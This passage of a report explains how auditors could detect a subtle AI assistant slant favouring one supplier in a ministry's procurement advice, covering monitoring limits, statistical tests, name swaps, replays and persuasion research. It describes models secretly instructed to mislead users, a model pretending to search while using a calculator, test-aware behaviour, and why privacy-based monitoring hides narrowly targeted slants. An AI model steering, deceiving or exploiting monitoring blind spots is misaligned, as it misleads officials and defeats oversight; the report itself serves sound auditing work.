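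Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 rated chats from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe distortion potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the increase to the new models, because it continued over several months, whereas a change caused by the release alone should have appeared at once. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have become rarer as the models improved, leaving personal chats as a larger share of the ratings. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of the trend, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

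The researchers used rated chats because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. With a year of ordinary transcripts, they could have ruled out the possibility that only the people giving ratings had changed.

### Why one ministry would disappear

The procurement ministry would not appear in any of Anthropic's published results. Tamkin and colleagues left out customers with zero data retention, Team and Enterprise customers, and API customers, who build their own software on the model. Sharma and colleagues also studied only consumers. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three outside institutions, Stanford, Oxford and METR, designed and ran their own studies with Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Each received results from about 250,000 chats, and Anthropic again excluded all business customers. METR's sample of coding chats covered the weeks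 before and after a model release, which let METR compare the two periods. If the data included ministries, an overseer could use the same design to find out whether a new version had changed the advice the ministry received.

Suppose Anthropic did include them, as far as their contracts allow. At 400 comparisons a week, a sample of one chat in a hundred would contain about four from the ministry. Clio would either discard a cluster that small or merge the four chats into a larger cluster about comparing bids. Analysing every chat might not help. If the ministry's assistant runs through a single API account, all 400 officials look like one customer, and a cluster from one account falls below the minimum number of accounts however many chats it contains. Even if the cluster passed, the first model would already have removed the supplier's name. A summary that did identify the ministry or the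 supplier would score 2 out of 5, and Clio would delete it.

All these steps would be working as intended. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that the system never analyses "any specific individual or customer's behavior" and that each insight reflects a meaningful diversity of users. The minimum group size hides anything peculiar to a small group, including influence aimed at one ministry. The more narrowly someone targets a slant, the better the privacy rules conceal it. A tendency that affects everyone, such as a preference for large, established companies, is much more likely to appear in the results.

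Anthropic recognises a similar problem with attackers, and keeps Clio's exact number of clusters secret because it would help them work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed. For safety investigations, Anthropic also turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit, lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, and includes some API traffic. It could therefore look for a slant in one ministry's chats if it had a reason to. But these investigations are for finding customers who break the rules, and the ministry's officials are not breaking any. Customers would have good grounds to object if Anthropic routinely searched their chats this way to see which suppliers they were choosing.

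The ratings from the study of 1.5 million chats would not reveal the slant either, even when added up. The screen would probably discard a routine comparison of ambulances. If it didn't, Opus would assess each reasonable recommendation separately and probably rate almost all of them "none". Sharma and colleagues examined chats one at a time for privacy reasons and list this among the study's limitations.

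### Running the same tools on the ministry's own logs

If the ministry has kept its transcripts, its auditors can run the same kind of analysis without waiting for the provider. They don't need to conceal details that identify the ministry, so they can keep suppliers' names in the descriptions, lower the minimum group size and open the chats behind any cluster that looks odd. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the prompts they used, and Sharma and colleagues published theirs.

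The analysis costs little. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for 100,000 chats at 2024 prices, assuming about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per chat. The ministry's chats would be longer because they include pages from the bids. At 20,000 tokens each, a year's 20,000 comparisons would cost about $100 at the same prices.

The auditors would probably begin by clustering the requests to learn which comparisons officials make most often. This could turn up subjects nobody had thought to ask about, such as ambulances. The auditors could then ask a model which supplier the assistant recommended in each chat, and count the answers. However, clustering would also show the employer patterns in officials' prompts, and officials may mind that more than they would mind a distant provider seeing them.

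Differential privacy could protect the officials if the ministry shared its totals with others. How much noise this requires depends on whom it has to protect. For a simple count, the standard deviation of the usual noise is about 1.4 times the largest number of recommendations that the protected party could have contributed, divided by ε. With an ε of 1, the ministry's figures would be:

| Protected party | Largest contribution | Typical noise | Effect on a surplus of 600 |
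|---|---|---|---|
| One chat | 1 | About 1 | Clearly visible |
| One official | 50 | About 70 | Still visible |
| The whole ministry | 20,000 | About 28,000 | Hidden |

The ministry could therefore publish a count that exposed the slant while still protecting each official, but it could not also hide its own contribution, because the slant is a fact about the ministry.

Smaller institutions would have to pool their results. A department of 40 officials that makes 2,000 comparisons a year would have an expected surplus of 60. Its result would be inconclusive, because chance and the noise added to protect each official would together typically shift the count by about 74. Twenty such departments would have a combined expected surplus of 1,200 and a typical variation of about 330, so chance would be unlikely to explain the surplus. Without the privacy noise, the typical variation would be only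 100, so protecting the officials would considerably weaken the evidence but still leave it useful.

The model that labels the chats can also create an apparent slant. Suppose the assistant is even-handed, but the labelling model mislabels 6% of recommendations of the rival as recommendations of the supplier, and never does the reverse. The supplier would appear to win 53% of the comparisons, exactly the lean the auditors are looking for. The auditors could check for this by reading 600 randomly chosen chats themselves. About 300 would recommend the rival, and the model would have mislabelled about 18 of those, enough for the auditors to notice that all the errors favoured the supplier.

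## Finding a consistent slant across many transcripts

Steering changes how often an assistant favors one option, so no single transcript can show it. If the ministry's assistant recommends the supplier in 53 of every 100 contests between evenly matched good bids, instead of 50, each of the three extra recommendations is still defensible.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in loan decisions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it rejected the first version because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, then approved the second because good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would satisfy a reviewer who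 saw only one version. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion as a reason, so reading its reasoning wouldn't have helped much either.

An auditor with a year of transcripts can compare the assistant's recommendations with a reference rate, swap the suppliers' names in logged requests, or replay the requests on another model.

### Comparing recommendations with a reference rate

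The simplest test doesn't require running the model again. The auditor first decides which transcripts to include, such as every comparison of the supplier with a particular rival that ends in a recommendation. The auditor then works out how often an even-handed adviser would have recommended the supplier, counts how often the assistant did, and checks whether chance could explain the gap. The ministry must have stored both the assistant's answers and the bids as the assistant received them, because the auditor needs the bids to work out what an even-handed adviser would have recommended.

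A reference rate of 50% is right only if the bids are equally good. Suppose the supplier has the better bid in 56% of contests. An even-handed assistant would recommend it about 56% of the time, and a rate of 53% would be a slant against it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the same problem with models that judge their own writing, because a model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right.

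To find the right rate, the ministry could ask people who haven't seen the assistant's advice to score a sample of bids with the company names removed. Past contract awards would be a cheaper reference but a riskier one, because if officials favoured the supplier before they began using the assistant, an assistant with the same bias would look impartial.

Published audits have struggled with this too. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put 2,070 consumer questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and recorded the top five recommendations in each answer. Tesla appeared in about nine out of ten of each model's answers about electric cars. The two American models strongly favoured American companies and places, and DeepSeek favoured them less. To check whether this reflected the real market, the researchers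 compared the recommendations with outside figures. Four of the ten biggest running-shoe brands by global sales were American, three European and three Asian, but the models mostly recommended American ones.

Some of these reference points are weak. Rienecker and colleagues asked GPT from Sweden to suggest a weekend getaway, and nine of its ten most frequent suggestions were US cities, which is odd given the distance. But they compared these with the cities that international travellers visit most, and eight of the top ten are in Asia, which would also be odd suggestions for a weekend trip from Sweden. Sales and visitor numbers measure popularity, so they can make a slant plausible but don't establish the right rate.

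Sometimes the transcript itself includes a baseline for comparison. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) collected 591,083 usable answers to 17,014 coding prompts from seven models that are now old. When the models wrote new code, they favoured services from Google and Amazon. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its answers about speech recognition. When the prompt included code that already used a particular service, the models sometimes replaced it without being asked. For example, when one of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a bug, it replaced a free speech recognition tool with a paid one from Google. An auditor can count such replacements without deciding which service is best, because the user has already chosen one.

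### How many transcripts the count needs

Two error rates determine the number of cases. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the number of cases in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

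Here p₁ and p₂ are the recommendation rates in the two groups, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for 5% significance and 80% power. If the rate moves from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 cases per group. The ministry makes 400 comparisons a week, so it would need:

| Change from 50% | Cases per group | Weeks to collect both groups |
|---|---|---|
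| 10 points | 385 | 2 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 8 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 22 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 49 |

Detecting a slant half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. The two groups compared might be the advice given before and after a change of model. If the ministry had used the Claude model that Anthropic designated on 31 August until Anthropic designated the next one on 9 November, it would have made about 4,000 comparisons with that model, slightly too few to detect a three-point change.

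Comparing one group with a fixed reference takes about half as many cases as the table lists for each group, because the reference has no chance variation of its own. If the auditor knows that the right rate is 50%, about 2,180 comparisons are enough to detect a three-point slant, and the ministry makes that many in five or six weeks. With that many, the test would still miss a real slant of that size one time in five.

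### Repeated cases and false alarms

These figures assume that every comparison is independent, but cases from the same office often resemble each other. An official may paste the same template into every request, or ask about the same two bids five times in a week, and the fifth answer adds little new evidence. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, such as an office, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those cases are. A ρ of 0 means they are no more alike than cases from different clusters, and 1 means they are identical. Dividing the number of cases by D gives the effective number. Medical researchers planning trials instead multiply the number of participants they would otherwise need by D. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a protocol for a study in Yemen,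 assumes 16 nurses per hospital and a ρ of 0.05. The design effect is therefore 1.75, which raises the number of nurses required from 93 to 163.

If each of the ministry's 400 officials makes 50 comparisons a year and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The 20,000 comparisons are then equivalent to about 5,800 independent ones, still enough to detect a three-point slant from a known 50%. But if the similarity is within departments, and 20 departments make 1,000 comparisons each, the design effect is about 51, and the year's comparisons are equivalent to only about 390 independent ones. The expected surplus of 600 recommendations would then be only slightly larger than the chance variation, which would be about 500, compared with about 70 if all the comparisons were independent.

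Collecting more transcripts from the same 20 departments would hardly help, because with a ρ of 0.05 no department can contribute more than 20 effective cases. The ministry would need about 110 departments to reach 2,180 effective cases, but six ministries of its size could reach that number by pooling their transcripts. Pooling can also help locate the cause. A slant that appears at many institutions with different software vendors probably comes from the model, while one that appears only at a single ministry more likely comes from its hidden instructions or its documents. However, the institutions have to measure the same thing. A court and a hospital may share no suppliers, but both could count how often the assistant prefers the current supplier to a challenger.

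Testing many suppliers also produces false alarms. A ministry that tests 150 suppliers at 5% significance should expect seven or eight false alarms even if the assistant favours none of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely, but with 150 tests the ministry needs about 2.5 times as many cases to keep the same power. The auditor could instead use the first half of the year's transcripts to choose the three most suspicious suppliers, then test only those three on the second half.

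Repeated checks on the same supplier also increase the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests each week's new transcripts would expect two or three a year. Arcuschin and colleagues, who added data in stages, used a rule that requires very strong evidence early on and less as the data accumulate. They also needed the Bonferroni correction, because they had a language model propose many attributes that might affect decisions. Their system found slants related to gender and race that earlier researchers had identified. It also found some that nobody had asked it to look for, such as one related to formal writing.

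### Swapping names and positions

A swap test compares the assistant with itself, so it doesn't need an outside reference rate. The auditor copies each logged request, swaps the two companies' names throughout, and runs both versions on the model that gave the original advice. If the assistant judges bids only on their content, it should recommend the same bid whichever name is on it.

Suppose the auditor does this with 1,000 requests, and in 800 of them the assistant picks the same bid both times. In 130 it picks whichever bid carries the supplier's name, and in 70 whichever carries the rival's. If names didn't matter, those 200 cases would split about evenly, give or take seven. The usual check for such pairs, McNemar's test, gives (130 − 70)² / (130 + 70) = 18, far above the 3.84 needed for 5% significance.

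This result is equivalent to a slant of 53 to 47, because a bid does six points better with the supplier's name on it than with the rival's. The swap test therefore measures a difference of six points, while the reference test measures one of three. It also compares each bid with itself, so most differences between bids and between offices cancel out. If a fifth of the pairs change, as in this example, the swap test needs about 430 logged requests to detect the slant with 80% power, compared with 2,180 for the reference test.

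The swap also helps to separate a slant from a justified preference, because only a preference for the company itself would follow its name to the other bid. In Chu and Hou (2026), *Incumbent Advantage*, three models chose between one well-known brand and nine invented ones. When all ten products had the same specifications, the models recommended the known brand in every one of 670 trials. But when they compared it with a single invented brand that had clearly better specifications, they picked the invented one about 97% of the time. An advantage of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings gave an invented brand an even chance of being chosen.

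The ministry's auditor should therefore concentrate on close contests. Suppose a fifth of contests are close and the assistant's slant appears only in those. A slant of three points overall would then be 15 points in the close contests, and comparing two periods would take about 170 close contests from each, instead of 4,350 contests of all kinds. But people have to decide which contests are close without looking at the assistant's answers, or the slant could affect the selection.

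For a swap test, the ministry needs the complete request, including the hidden instructions and the documents the assistant received. Without a delivery report, for example, a clear contest could look close. Changing the names may not disguise a bid, because a model could recognise a company from its address or product names. Changing too much can produce strange combinations. Arcuschin and colleagues' system, for example, generated a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. A company's name can also be relevant because it links the company to its record. If the rival delivered late last winter, exchanging the names in the delivery report would wrongly attribute the delay to the supplier. The auditor has to decide before the test which facts belong to the bid and which to the company.

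The order of the bids matters too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, using job, loan and medical applications with names that suggested different races and genders. In 36 planned comparisons, they found no demographic difference that survived correction for multiple tests. Applicants listed first ranked slightly higher, and this effect was at least as large as any demographic effect on the same rankings, though the difference between the two could be chance. If the ministry's software lists bids alphabetically and the supplier's name begins with A, a preference for the first bid would look like a preference for the supplier. To separate the two, the auditor needs four versions of each request, with both assignments of names to bids in both orders.

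Allowing a neutral answer can also hide a preference. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models tied every set of applications that differed only in the name. They also tied those that differed only in a hobby, so the ties weren't specific to race. Chu and Hou made models recommend one of several products that differed only in brand, and the models always chose the famous one. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among audits of decision models. One audit found that swapping pronouns changed between 1% and 18% of verdicts, while another found no demographic effect and attributed this partly to models choosing a "don't know" option. Logged requests are less prone to this problem, because real bids differ and officials usually want a recommendation.

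Finding no slant is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in the rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The ministry could add a line favouring the supplier to the hidden instructions in a test copy and see whether the swap test detects the slant. Vohra and Ravikiran also corrected an apparent racial gap of 0.32 points, which arose because the groups had received different applications. It shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same ones.

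A name swap can't detect a preference for how a bid is written. In Chu and Hou's experiments, adding invented clinical evidence to a product's description helped it as much as an extra 0.17 stars. A model may also prefer its own style. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites evidence from 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations that models strongly favour job applications written by a model of their own family, regardless of quality. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that the preference is much less consistent when both résumés come from models. If the supplier drafts its bids with the model the ministry uses to compare them, the auditor could have a different model rewrite both bids in the same style, then rerun the comparison.

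### Political slant and the missing neutral answer

An auditor can estimate how often a supplier has the better bid, but there is no agreed rate at which a model should favour one side of a political dispute. Measured positions also shift with how the question is asked. When Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models a political test in 300 configurations, their positions depended significantly on the instructions, the language and the answer format.

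A model's slant can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) analysed 30,990 answers from six leading models. All six leaned left on standard questionnaires. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six moved right of centre. An auditor who replays a ministry's requests therefore has to leave in any clues about the official who wrote them.

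*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models against real votes. The comparison can show which parties a model resembles, but not which position would be neutral.

Paired prompts avoid this problem by checking whether a model treats both sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for one party's healthcare policy and a matching request for the other's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

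Anthropic used its own model as the grader, but GPT-5's grades matched that model's on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. The setup is a bigger concern. Anthropic tested Claude with hidden instructions that ask for even-handedness but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none, so the scores are little evidence of how an assistant would behave under a ministry's own instructions. A model could also help both sides equally well and still lean one way when an official asks a neutral question.

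OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) graded answers to about 500 test questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. The company then ran the same grader on a sample of real ChatGPT answers and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed signs of political bias. This is reassuring about open bias, but most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics, and a grader that scores each answer separately would again miss a small, consistent slant.

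Many documents that officials request contain no explicit recommendation to count. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in descriptions of international conflicts and has a judge model compare the two answers on five dimensions. The judge supports each score with quotations and names the favoured country. A refusal counts as bias only if it happens for one country and not the other. The ministry could score its longer briefing notes in the same way, by comparing each with the version in which the suppliers' names are swapped.

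### Replaying requests on another model

In a counterfactual replay, the auditor can also change the model and keep the requests the same. The auditor gives the ministry's stored requests to a different model or an earlier version and compares how often each model recommends the supplier. This could show whether a slant began with a particular version.

OpenAI has tried this to predict how new models will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut conversations off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. Grading models then measured the frequency of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. After each release, the researchers compared these forecasts with the real rates.

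When a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had previously caused failures. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many rates stayed about the same. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2.

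These errors concern rare behaviours, so they can't be applied directly to a recommendation rate near 50%. But the supplier's surplus of 600 recommendations is only 6% of the expected 10,000, and a small flaw in the replay could create or hide a difference of that size.

Williams and colleagues found the source of their largest errors by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations on GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched the live ones, but some didn't, because the replay system differed from the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The ministry's auditor needs the same control. If the original model recommends the supplier 53% of the time in the logs but 50% in the replay, something other than the model has changed, such as the hidden instructions or the retrieved documents.

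Documents and tools are the hardest part to reproduce. The study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so it didn't cover anything like the ministry's comparisons. In a separate test on coding agents, another model imitated the tools' results. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated work for real work only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, when the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. If the ministry had saved the pages its assistant retrieved, it could reuse them, but a different model might search for a page the original never opened.

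Replaying requests on another company's model also can't reveal a slant that both models share. All three of Chu and Hou's models chose the famous brand every time, so replaying one model's requests on another would have shown no difference. If two models agree on a supplier, either its bids are better or both models favour it, and the auditor has to swap the suppliers' names to find out which.

Once the provider retires a version, the auditor can no longer run the control or the swap test on it and can only count its original recommendations. Testing its successor can show what future advice might look like, but cannot explain why the retired version's advice leaned towards the supplier. The ministry should therefore run both tests while it is still using the model.

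An outside vendor can change a model's hidden instructions without changing the model itself, and may not announce it. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes without seeing the instructions. An auditor asks a model the same set of questions many times on two dates and uses an embedding model to measure how similar the average answers from the two dates are. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles each question's answers between the dates. If almost none of the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones, something has probably changed.

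The method correctly classified all 50 pairs in a test based on Grok 4's real instructions, and 95% to 100% of pairs in tests with invented religious or political instructions. However, it detects any change in the answers, including a harmless change of tone. An alarm would give the ministry a date from which to compare recommendations.

Regulators without access to private logs can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method was still useful for rough comparisons between models. WildChat doesn't include ministries' hidden instructions or bids, so it is much better suited to finding general tendencies than a preference for one supplier.

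A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in a replayed conversation. The original logs avoid this problem because they record what the model did during real work. Realistic replays seem to reduce the risk. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

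## Linking what the model said to what the institution decided

A swap test can show that the ministry's assistant favours a supplier, but the supplier gains nothing unless officials act on the advice. They may skim the answer, disagree with it, or have made up their minds before asking. To find out whether the assistant changed who won contracts, an auditor has to trace its advice through the official's opinion, the memo and the final decision, and estimate what the ministry would have decided without it.

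### Records for each step

| Step | What the auditor needs to know | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the assistant recommended | The full transcript |
| Belief | Whether the official changed their mind | The official's choice before asking and again afterwards |
| Draft | Whether the advice reached the memo | Saved versions of the memo, with times and authors |
| Decision | Whether the memo settled the contract | Minutes, bid scores, written reasons and the signed award |
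| Comparison | What would have happened otherwise | Similar decisions made without the assistant or with another version |

The ministry is least likely to have a record of what the official would have chosen before asking the assistant, because nobody writes that down unless told to. A box to tick for the preferred option before the assistant opens would be enough. Written reasons are easier to find but harder to trust, since an official may cite the assistant's argument for a choice made on other grounds. The assistant's mistakes can be more useful evidence. If it invents a figure for late deliveries and the same figure appears in the memo and the minutes, its advice clearly reached both documents, though it may not have changed the decision.

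The effect also weakens between the recommendation and the contract. Suppose that recommending the supplier instead of the rival changes the official's choice in 40% of contests, and that this changes who wins the contract in half of those. A lean of three points in the recommendations then becomes 0.6 points in the contracts, or 120 of the year's 20,000 contests. An auditor comparing two periods, with the usual error rates, would need about 109,000 contests from each to detect 0.6 points, which together is nearly eleven years of the ministry's work. Detecting the three-point lean in the recommendations takes 4,350 from each. The auditor will therefore usually do better to measure the lean in the transcripts, measure separately how strongly a recommendation affects decisions, and multiply the two.

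### How far a chatbot moves opinions

Strong evidence shows that chatbots can change people's opinions when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports an experiment in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the chatbot moved them 9.4 points towards its assigned position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

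Officials are more likely to read an answer than to debate it. The same experiment also tested 200-word written messages. Conversation was more persuasive than a message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Going by these figures, a message alone moved people by about 7 points.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, whereas telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. That instruction also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that the fact-checking system rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. An auditor looking for emotional appeals could easily miss this kind of persuasion because it looks like thorough research.

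A model's persuasive effect can fade considerably within months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI models more persuasive than every group of people tested, including professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, a model persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. But an official who signs a contract the day after reading a model's advice has acted before the effect fades.

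Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", so asking officials whether the assistant misled them would be a weak test.

These models had instructions to persuade, and the ministry's assistant presumably doesn't. Frantzi and colleagues' uninstructed model still shifted views on feminism, but by only 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A measurable slant can also accompany better decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected it to push choices further apart. When they made the chatbot much more sycophantic, the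 convergence shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. An auditor who finds a slant in the transcripts therefore can't assume that the ministry would have decided better without the assistant.

### How suggestions enter a draft

A writing assistant that only offers to finish a sentence can also influence its user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers in a later survey.

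*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. Most didn't recognise the bias, and warning them about it made little difference. The surveys came after the writing task, so they show an immediate change in attitude but not whether it lasted.

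If people can absorb a suggestion without accepting it, the ministry would need a record of the suggestions that officials saw and ignored, in addition to saved versions of a memo.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone feeling pushed. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. Still, an official could agree with every sentence in a memo about ambulances and never think to ask about the rival's repair network, because the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

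### AI-written text in official documents

Outsiders who can't get transcripts can look for signs of AI in what governments publish. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. In 2021, before chatbots were common, the detector flagged almost nothing. By 2026, it flagged an average of 7% of the text in the Chinese documents and 5% in the American ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The highest figure, 13%, was for China's internet regulator. The White House science office's releases and AI-related documents in the US Federal Register showed no signal. Pangram helped fund the work, and independent evidence of the detector's accuracy in Chinese is limited.

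Parliaments show a similar trend. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on versions that AI models wrote from summaries of those texts. When applied to newer texts, the classifier indicated that undisclosed AI use had increased steadily from 2022 onwards. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the share of congressional press releases with at least one unspaced long dash rose from about 13% to 24.8% after four years of stability. Dash use can suggest a change across thousands of releases, but it isn't enough to identify the author of any one of them.

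All these estimates measure the use of AI in writing, not its influence on decisions. If a politician who has already chosen a position asks a model to put it into formal prose, a detector would flag the speech even though the model had no influence on its substance. If an official reads an assistant's comparison of suppliers, chooses the supplier it ranks highest and writes the memo without AI, the detector would not flag the memo even though the assistant may have influenced the choice.

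Such estimates are more useful as a reason to ask for records, because official answers can be narrow. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that a ministry, answering a freedom of information request, stated that its minister did not use chatbots "in his capacity as Digital Minister". Suvanto and colleagues cite Inter-Parliamentary Union guidelines that call for parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. An auditor could then at least find the right model to test.

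### Experiments that measured decisions

The "human decision sabotage" test in Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) was an early attempt to test how a misleading model affects human decisions. Participants made fictional business decisions that involved more material than they could absorb without an AI model's help. The model had secret instructions to lead them to the wrong decision without seeming suspicious. Some versions pushed harder than others, and a control version didn't try to influence anyone.

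People who used the most aggressive version were less likely to decide correctly, but they also became more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work, while others accepted its advice without question. Anthropic therefore thought that apathy or excessive trust, rather than skilful manipulation, might explain the mistakes. The experiment was small and artificial, and used models that are now old. It couldn't rule out that the subtler versions had an effect of a few percentage points, which is the size that matters in the ministry.

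A later experiment with a similar design found that disclosing a chatbot's motive may not reduce its influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was just as large when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive were significantly less effective. Few procurement contests have such an obvious right answer, so officials comparing two good bids would have even less reason to resist a chatbot's recommendation.

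*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment that tested a bias closer to the ministry's. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, four of whom were equally qualified but differed in race. They chose once without AI advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, and their choices tended to mirror the bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on rates found in real models.

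Doctors can resist some bad advice, but they do so less often when a source seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer clinical questions, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model, but in only 2 of 25 if they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers appeared well supported. But an assistant that attaches a real delivery report to a slightly unfair conclusion would have the same advantage of appearing well supported.

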